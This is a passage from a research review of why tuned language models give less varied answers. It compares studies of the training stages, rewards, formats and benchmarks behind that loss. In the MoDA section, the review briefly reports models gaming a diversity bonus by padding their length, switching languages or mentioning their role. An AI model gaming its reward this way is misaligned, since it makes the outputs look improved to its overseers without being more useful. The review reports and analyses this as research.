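Ordinary training removed more than half of the distinct answers, and changing the reward prevented this loss. This is strong evidence that a reward with no term for variety was a cause in this setup. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, with 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING.

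The size of the gain is less certain. The benchmark counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on human annotations, and DARLING's classifier learned from the same annotations, so the benchmark measures something close to what DARLING optimizes. One of the paper's examples also shows a drawback. A user asks for a single store that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The starting model replies "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three different stores in four answers, but adds a paragraph of reasons each time.

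In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed how training examples are chosen instead of changing the reward. Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Ordinary DPO often pairs the best and worst of a set of samples, while DivPO pairs the most unusual of the good answers with the most common of the bad ones.

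In one of their tests, the model had to give a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10 percent of the time, even though any correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. DivPO produced up to 45.6 percent more variety in these attributes than DPO, and in a story task it increased variety by 74.6 percent while keeping a similar win rate. But in the later comparison by Li and colleagues, DivPO's answers were more varied than GRPO's and won less often.

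The same experiments support the idea that a loss of variety during tuning leads to further loss. With DPO, the model lost more variety when it kept generating new training samples than when the samples stayed fixed. As its answers became more alike, so did the examples it learned from.

Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler correction, dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group of samples. In a grid task with four equally good outcomes, GRPO settled mostly on one, while the corrected version found all four. The improvement was much smaller in a four-dimensional version of the task. The method also requires a way to tell when two outcomes are the same, which is easy for positions on a grid, but for stories someone must first decide which differences matter.

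### Raters who prefer familiar text

A reward that ignores variety doesn't explain why one answer becomes more common than others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters favor typical text. They cite psychology findings that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. If raters give higher scores to familiar answers than to equally good unfamiliar ones, a reward model will learn to do the same.

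To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how likely a base model found each answer. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

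π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the bias acts like a lower temperature. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and an answer that was twice as likely as another before tuning becomes four times as likely afterward. This favors the most conventional joke or story ending.

Some of the bias measured in the rating data could be a preference for better writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, tone or length, and the more typical one may be more helpful. A bias toward typical answers also can't explain why text-davinci-002 reordered the random numbers. Like a lower temperature, such a bias keeps equally useful answers in the same order of probability.

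### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The researchers reasoned that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a particular joke when the user requests one joke but a varied set when the user requests a distribution.

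The researchers tested models on poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 answers per topic, in batches of five when the prompt asked for several at once. They scored variety by how much the answers differed in meaning, with a maximum of 100, and averaged the scores over several models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
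| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Asking for a list, even without probabilities, accounts for 59 to 89 percent of the gain in the table. Human raters saw almost no difference for jokes when the prompt also asked for probabilities, but found the poems and stories somewhat more varied. Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing, especially in smaller models, though asking larger models to reason first avoided this.

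*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested asking a model for probabilities and found that it did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8 percent of the possible answers with the plain list prompt and 84.3 percent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 88.6 and 89.8 percent, respectively.

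Both kinds of list work, which shows that tuned models can still produce many of the answers they seldom give when asked for one. This is weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing. If example answers or errors in the reward model had caused it instead, a list could still make the answers more varied, because the earlier items are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

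### One speaker instead of many

In another comment on janus's post, Branwen suggested that tuning removes a model's uncertainty about whom it is imitating. A base model's samples vary partly because the prompt leaves it unclear who is speaking. Training against a single reward, which merges the tastes of all the raters, teaches the model that it is always the same agent, so its answers lose that source of variety.

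Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of writer, each with a different favorite number that they always give. A model that doesn't know which kind is writing has 3.32 bits of entropy in its answer, and this falls to zero if the model becomes certain. But a fair die roll has 2.58 bits of entropy whoever reports it, so a model that has settled on one speaker should still give varied rolls.

Branwen used this distinction to explain why text-davinci-002 could give varied numbers when it imitated a Python session. Python's random numbers don't depend on the user's personality. But the die prompts are evidence against his explanation, because the model favored the highest number there too.

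In his own comment, Christiano suggested the simpler view that much of fine-tuning consists of learning to give the answer to which the model already gave the highest probability, as if training had scaled up all its raw scores. This tendency would carry over to unfamiliar prompts, including the story about LaMDA's lawyer, without any change in who the model imitates. He added that tuning obviously does something slightly more sophisticated. Typicality bias would have much the same effect, since it multiplies every log probability by γ.

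Neither view fits all of janus's observations. Scaling alone can't reorder the random numbers, and it should have narrowed the Python session too. The idea of a single speaker explains the Python session but not the die.

Removing the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from a tuned model's reply, is a better test. This should make little difference if tuning scaled up every score everywhere, but it should bring back some variety if the markers cause the model to write as the assistant.

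In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the same five instruction-tuned models with and without the template on nine tasks, including stories, everyday questions and news headlines. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story prompts, removing the template doubled the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked for random news with the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science.

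They also tried two intermediate formats, one that kept the layout but replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and one that used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both produced less varied answers than the bare instruction. With the full template, the models' token entropy was also lower early in the answer, which suggests that the answer's direction was fixed sooner.

These results support the idea that tuning ties narrow habits to the role of the assistant, and they are consistent with janus's finding that a simulated Python session worked less well inside a chat. They don't show that a bare instruction recovers the full variety of the base model, because the main comparison was between formats of the same tuned model. Some of the extra variety may also come from text that drifts away from the task. Changing the format can also make answers worse, depending on the task. Yun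 and colleagues found that using the same format in tuning and in use was crucial for grade-school math and for following precise instructions, but made little difference to factual questions.

Branwen suggested training the model on many speakers. Developers could label each rating with the number of the rater who made it, then ask the model to answer as a rater who wasn't in the training data. If 100 raters had each given a different kind of answer, the model would have no single kind to default to for rater 101.

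*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests a related idea, using numbered roles instead of real raters. Its method, MoDA, prompts one model as role 1, role 2 and so on, and gives a bonus to answers unlike those from the other roles. An answer earns the bonus only if it reaches a quality threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on general ability tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points.

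MoDA also rewards variety directly, so it does not isolate the effect of having several speakers. Users can leave out the role number to get the model's ordinary behavior. The researchers had to penalize excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role, because a model can use all three to make its answers look different without making them more useful.

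## Which stage of training removes the variety?

The stage that removes the most variety differs from model to model. In one controlled study, RLHF made a summarization model far more repetitive than supervised fine-tuning had. In another, supervised fine-tuning alone removed most of the base model's variety. The training data also matter, and fine-tuning on broader data can restore some of the lost variety.

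### What each study compared

The 2022 reports compared a base model with text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, so they showed the effect of a kind of supervised fine-tuning, not of RLHF. Kirk and colleagues compared a supervised fine-tuned model with the same model after RLHF, and did not include the base model in their diversity tests. The two comparisons cover different training steps, so a loss of variety in one doesn't contradict a loss in the other.

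To measure how much variety each stage removes, researchers need copies of one model saved after each stage. OpenAI did not release such copies of its 2022 models, but the developers of the open Olmo models do release them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 that share one base model.

### Four measures of variety

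Each of these studies samples several answers to a prompt and scores how much they differ, so the result depends on what counts as a difference.

**Distinct n-grams** measure wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the simplest score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers. Longer texts contain more of them, so both Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues use a version adjusted for length:

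EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3,000 n-grams, the denominator is about 2,912, so a set with 1,456 different n-grams scores 0.5. Both studies average the score over n-grams of one to five tokens.

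The **sentence embedding** score measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of each pair of answers. A score of 0 means the answers all have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they have little in common.

**Entailment** measures logical content. A classifier estimates whether a statement in one answer implies or contradicts a statement in another. Karouzos and colleagues give a set of answers a score of 0 if they all imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and more than 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. The earlier study uses a different scale, on which scores can be negative.

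**The Vendi score** estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains:

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and 16 unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated answers, each repeated eight times, score 2. Karouzos and colleagues calculate this score from the same embeddings as their measure of meaning, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

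All four can miss the kind of sameness Branwen described, in which stories vary in wording but follow the same course. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tracked the emotional arc and type of opening in models' stories. Both had become less varied, even after training designed to preserve diversity.

### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The reward model was trained on human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its summarization project.

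They then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Per-input diversity is the average score of the 500 sets. For across-input diversity, they took one summary of each post and scored all 500 together.

RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning, and slightly reduced across-input diversity. The entailment scores did not differ meaningfully. The LLaMA scores appear only in charts, but Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment on OPT, another family of base models from Meta, and printed those scores. For the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, they were:

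| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entailment | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, the 16 summaries of a post were almost identical in meaning. The entailment score also fell steeply, unlike in the LLaMA experiment. Across summaries of different posts, RLHF lowered the embedding measure of diversity by 0.10 for the smallest OPT model, by 0.02 to 0.05 for the three middle sizes, and not at all for the largest. The evidence that RLHF reduces variety is therefore much stronger for answers to the same prompt than for answers to different prompts.

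This weakens the link the paper draws to janus. Kirk and colleagues credit janus's post with the hypothesis that RLHF pushes a model toward one style whatever the input, and they describe the small drop in diversity across inputs as the first rigorous demonstration of it. The hypothesis fits the model that turned every story into a wedding party better than it fits text-davinci-002, whose stock endings varied with the prompt.

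Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the across-input drop. They used best-of-N, in which the supervised model generates 16 summaries and the reward model picks one, without further training. The chosen summaries varied across posts about as much as the supervised model's own, or more, in both wording and meaning. Choosing by reward therefore did not cause the drop by itself. The paper does not give per-input scores for best-of-N, which would have been more relevant to FeedME's selection of samples by rating.

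A stronger KL penalty made the model's summaries worse and reduced their per-input diversity. This is surprising because, with a strong enough penalty, the optimal model would be the supervised model, which is more varied. The trained models were therefore probably some way from the optimum, or the penalties tested were too weak to show this effect. In DeepMind's earlier experiment with a question-writing model, by contrast, a stronger penalty preserved more variety, so the penalty is not a reliable explanation for why text-davinci-003 gave more varied numbers than text-davinci-002.

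In their first tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models. They suspected that their metrics might be the problem, since these suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Another possible explanation is the training data. Both models came from AlpacaFarm, which had trained its supervised model on answers from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The supervised model may therefore have inherited some of the narrowness that the researchers were looking for.

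### Losses at each stage in earlier studies

Other studies followed models through more of their training, and their results differ on which stage removes the most variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished answers. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently, so a study that measures only one could attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

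*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the training stages of two earlier Olmo models. Preference optimization with DPO reduced diversity much more than supervised fine-tuning did, as measured by recall and MAUVE, which both compare a model's text with reference text. Olmo 2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right, but this stage had little effect on diversity.

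*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 with three preregistered comparisons. The researchers collected ten answers to each of 300 prompts at every stage and measured how surprising each new answer was, given the earlier ones. Diversity fell at every stage, including the last, and all three comparisons were statistically significant. This need not contradict the other result for Olmo 2, because a drop can be consistent across prompts and still be small.

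For reasoning tasks, the evidence points to supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that during this stage a single attempt became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right quickly fell. This happened because the model was settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse the fall.

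These studies used different models, data, tasks and measures. Any of these differences could explain why one attributes the loss of variety to preference training and another to supervised fine-tuning.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues kept the base model fixed and compared three lines of models trained from it, each with 7 billion parameters.

- In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
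- The Instruct line had the same three stages, but its supervised data came from more sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, mostly with checkable rewards.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, stories, math, programming and contested questions. They removed the reasoning from the Think models' output before scoring it. The table shows how much the embedding score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

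| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is measured from the base model, but supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct line started from the Think model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. That Think model had 38 percent of the base model's variety, and fine-tuning on the Instruct data raised this by 24 points, to 62 percent. Variety increased on 13 of the 15 tasks. The exceptions were WildBench and IFEval, two sets of user instructions.

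Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data, since two related teacher models will write more uniform answers than a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. Retraining might restore some variety to a collapsed model whatever the data. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset. Without that test, the abstract's claim that data composition determines the collapse is too strong. In the body of the paper, the researchers write more cautiously that the collapse varies with data composition.

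The order of the stages also affects how much variety each one appears to remove. DPO reduced variety by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think having little left to lose. That can only be part of the reason, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety in Think (about 11 percent) than in Instruct (37 percent). The Instruct line's preference data also added longer conversations and pairs of answers judged by a GPT model.

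Averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. On CRUXEval, which asks models to work out what a program does, supervised fine-tuning lowered the Instruct model's variety by only 9 points, and DPO then lowered it by another 63.

### Why RL-Zero does not clear RLHF

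The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning does not have to cause severe collapse. But most of them had also improved little, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the base model was right on 56 percent of first attempts and the RL-Zero models on 50 to 61 percent, compared with 93 percent for Think.

One variant, trained longer on code, is an exception. It solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on the first attempt, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. But its programs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's.

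The type of reward also matters. Unlike a checkable reward, a reward model fitted to human preferences can score one good answer higher than another. Karouzos and colleagues report that the variant trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, and the first code variant kept 88 percent.

The variant with general rewards is probably the closest to RLHF. Its average score over the 15 tasks is about 85 percent, the lowest of the six. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, a language model judge preferred this variant's answers to the base model's in 77 percent of comparisons, but the variant kept only 49 percent of the variety. The improvement in quality doesn't fully explain the loss, since two other variants lost almost as much variety on Alpaca without a similar improvement.

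None of the three Olmo 3 lines went through RLHF in the strict sense, which uses PPO and a reward model fitted to human rankings. The results therefore can't show how much variety RLHF would have removed from the same base model.

### Effects of the measure, temperature and format

Tuning Olmo 3 often increased the variety of its wording. The final Think model's stories used more varied words than the base model's, but they were more similar to one another. The adjusted n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective answers to 2.6.

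Part of the rise in the n-gram score could come from repetition within the base model's answers. The measure pools the n-grams of all 16 answers, so an answer that repeats itself lowers the score even if it differs from the other 15. But in the summarization experiment with OPT, variety in both wording and meaning collapsed, so these measures do not always disagree.

The sampling temperature can explain little of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average embedding score was 0.368 instead of 0.323. The lower temperature made the base model look somewhat less varied, so the study slightly understates the total loss.

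The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the Think models' answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer directly. They conclude that this did not restore diversity on any task and that the collapse lies in the models' weights.

Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summarization. On the three summarization tasks, the final Think model's embedding scores rose from 0.161 to 0.323, from 0.091 to 0.220, and from 0.092 to 0.167. The score of 0.323 is close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the new variety may have come from mistakes. The experiment did not test the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found could narrow a model's answers by itself.

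### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model attempts a math problem 16 times and gives the correct answer eight times and eight different wrong answers, while a tuned model gives the correct answer all 16 times. The tuned model's answers are less varied, but few users would object to losing the wrong ones.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They calculated the embedding score for all 16 answers, then for the correct ones only. On GSM8K, the score for all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. The score for correct answers fell less, from 0.135 to 0.050, so correct solutions had also become more alike.

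The paper attributes 83 percent of the loss of variety on IFEval to narrowing among correct answers. The share is 57 to 64 percent for math, 38 percent for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10 percent for HumanEval. These shares are approximate, because the printed scores for the final Think model give about 70 percent for GSM8K, a math benchmark, and 65 percent for MBPP. The order of the tasks is the same either way.

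The comparison is also limited because the base and tuned models' correct answers come from partly different sets of problems. A prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, and a weak base model does so mostly on easy problems. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model was rarely correct.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the method can't be used for them. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, both Think and Instruct kept only 22 percent of the base model's variety. Better writing may explain some of that loss, but the removal of wrong answers can't.

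### Models that are too varied

Supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues showed how by splitting the expected error in a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, into three parts:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

Here p is the probability of an answer among the people the model should imitate, q is its probability in the tuned model, and b is the average of q minus p over many training runs. The variance is the random error between runs, and the other two parts come from systematic error. Only the third part can be negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and it can then outweigh the other two.

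For example, suppose 70 percent of people choose one answer and 30 percent choose another. Two people then agree 58 percent of the time. If every training run produces a model that splits its answers evenly, two of the model's answers agree only 50 percent of the time. The variance is zero, the second part is 0.08 and the third is −0.16, for a total of −0.08.

To test the formula, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, models trained from scratch on the smallest datasets were too varied, but most of those trained on more data were too repetitive.

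They also proved that the error in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of 0.01, for instance, limits the error to 0.1. A model that imitates its target closely must therefore have about as much variety as the target.

In their experiments with survey answers, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys when given more than about 3,000 examples. Smaller datasets could make a model's answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human level, but its collision probability on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 times that of the respondents before it recovered.

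On programming problems, two models, both from the Qwen family, started out more varied than human programmers, so an instruction-tuned model can also have too much variety for a task. Some of the excess may have been errors, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

### What this changes about the 2022 argument

These studies help explain how text-davinci-002 could collapse without RLHF. The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on text from other models, and the FeedME data also included such text. The resemblance is partial because FeedME also used human-written answers. OpenAI did not publish the proportions.

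RLHF can also reduce variety, and the November 2022 correction did not show otherwise. In the summarization experiments, RLHF removed much of the variety that supervised fine-tuning had left. This is consistent with Branwen's impression that text-davinci-003 wrote more uniform poems than text-davinci-002. It is also compatible with text-davinci-003's more varied random numbers, since a training stage's effect depends on the task and on the model it starts from.

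The mistake in 2022 was to infer the training method from the collapse. Think and Instruct ended with 38 and 34 percent of their base model's variety, but nearly all of one model's loss occurred in supervised fine-tuning, while much of the other's occurred in DPO. An outside API user who could sample only the two finished models would have had little chance of telling which stage caused the loss.

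## How much variety do tuned models lose, and where does it matter?

Tuned models give too little variety for tasks that need random or original answers, and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all repeat themselves on open-ended questions. How much this matters depends on the task, and users can often get other answers by asking for them. A tuned model can give a wider range of usable answers than its base model, because much of what a base model writes is unusable.

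### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran the closest successor to janus's random-number test. Unlike outsiders in 2022, they had several tuned models known to share one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had both followed by reinforcement learning.

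In one experiment, researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with a small peak at 7. Every tuned model had a much taller peak at 7, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. By the chi-squared measure of distance from an even distribution, the tuned models were at least roughly ten times as uneven as the base models. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least uneven of the tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter models were all more uneven than their smaller counterparts.

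People also favor 7 when they name a random number, so the base model could have learned the preference from human text. Tuning then seems to have exaggerated it. In 2022, by contrast, janus saw that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to the base model's.

Raising the temperature did not help here either. West and Potts raised it for the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers they generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers.

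In the next test, each model gave ten numbers in one answer. The numbers' overall frequencies became more even, and those from the three large Tulu models were more even than the base model's. But the tuned models had learned what people think a random list looks like, and they avoided repeating a number within a list. Every tuned model's lists most often had no repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers have no repeats only about once in 650 lists. The most common number of repeats in such draws is three, as it was for the base models.

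One weakness of the comparison is that the tuned models received their prompts in a chat template while the base models did not, and the wording sometimes differed slightly. The format can narrow a tuned model's answers by itself, so it may account for some of the gap.

### Games that punish predictability

A player who favors one move in rock paper scissors will lose to an opponent who notices. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

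| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, with DPO and reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The base model also did best among the smaller models, although the supervised model came within four points of it in rock paper scissors. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

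An opponent that can read a model's probabilities is a worst case. A person would have to infer the model's habits from its past moves and would win less often, so the scores are a better measure of predictability than of likely losses. West and Potts suggest that this predictability could be a weakness in software agents that bargain on a user's behalf. They add that it might be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

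### Originality in poems

West and Potts also asked the large base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model for four-line poems on everyday subjects. For each of four subjects, they entered five poems per model in three contests, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Paid raters made 720 pairwise comparisons in all.

The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four subjects. It won once for preference and never for pleasantness. Its poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. Across all poems, raters' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This fits Branwen's suspicion that labelers' tastes had made ChatGPT's poems alike, since training on such preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality.

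The tuned models' printed poems varied little. One model began all five of its poems about sleep with the word "Softly" and used only two opening lines across its five poems about coffee.

With four subjects and one winner per contest, these results are suggestive at best. A contest also favors a model whose poems vary widely in quality, because its worst entries don't count against it. Someone who wants a single poem that is reliably good would care more about median quality, which was higher for the tuned models.

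### Simulated people

Some researchers propose using language models in place of human subjects in surveys and experiments. To replace them, a model needs to reproduce the differences between people as well as the average answer. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests whether models do this, using five pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. In four pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions, and one had also been trained on preferences, mostly from an AI. The fifth pair consisted of the base model Llama 2 and Meta's chat version, which had gone through RLHF.

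The first task used 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and 150 simulated people. Each person named the color they most associated with a word, then answered the same question again. Asking twice helps separate disagreement between people from randomness in each person's answers, which pooled answers can't do. If half of a group always answers red and the other half always answers blue, the pooled answers look the same as those from a group in which everyone picks red or blue at random each time.

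Murthy and colleagues therefore compared the average color difference between two people's answers with the difference between one person's two answers. A large gap means that individuals have different associations. For each word, the score is:

d = average of |D(same person) − D(different people)| / √2

D is the perceived difference between two colors. Real people scored 15.82 on average.

In the second task, respondents judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each thing. Among real people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians.

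*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that no model reached the human score in the color task. The preference-trained models scored about the same as or lower than their counterparts without preference training, except for the Gemma pair when the researchers varied the temperature. Most models also fell short in the similarity task, but a few without preference training reached the human level. The summary's claim that no model approaches human diversity is therefore a little too strong.

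The usual ways of simulating different people did not work well. Giving the model a persona with a race, gender, age, hometown and job added less variety than putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. Scrambled text can make answers differ, but that is no reason to think they differ in the way real people's answers do. The color task was also harder to compare with the human data, because people clicked on one of 88 color samples while models wrote a six-digit color code.

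### How many different answers commercial models give

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measured variety in 20 tuned models, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used 100 prompts of their own and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew ten answers to each at a temperature of 1. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as a new answer.

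A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs made these judgments. It agreed with people on 79 percent of 100 test pairs according to the main text, or 71 percent according to an appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

The benchmark also scores usefulness. It imagines a user who looks at one answer and then asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8. For k answers, the score is:

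utility = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, and one that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
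| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Small models often gave more distinct answers than large ones from the same family, though this is not always an advantage. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but many were poor, and its utility was below GPT-4o's.

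Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Although they all worked or studied at the same institution, their answers were more varied than those of most leading models. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars. The five printed answers from GPT-4o were all the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave five numbers between 13 and 17. The eight people gave numbers from 7 to 20, but five of them chose 17 or higher. People's invented rolls may also lean high, which gives some support to the idea that text-davinci-002's tendency to give high rolls began as imitation.

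*NoveltyBench* did not test base models, so it shows how tuned models compare with people, not how much variety tuning removed.

### Whether different companies' models converge

Asking several companies' models gives a user more variety only if those models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

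Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, most models answered a request for a metaphor about time by saying that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause but suggested shared training data or training on other models' output.

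They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If reward models give such answers arbitrarily different scores, training can turn the difference into a strong preference. However, correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrower, so the result doesn't prove that reward models are especially bad at scoring these answers.

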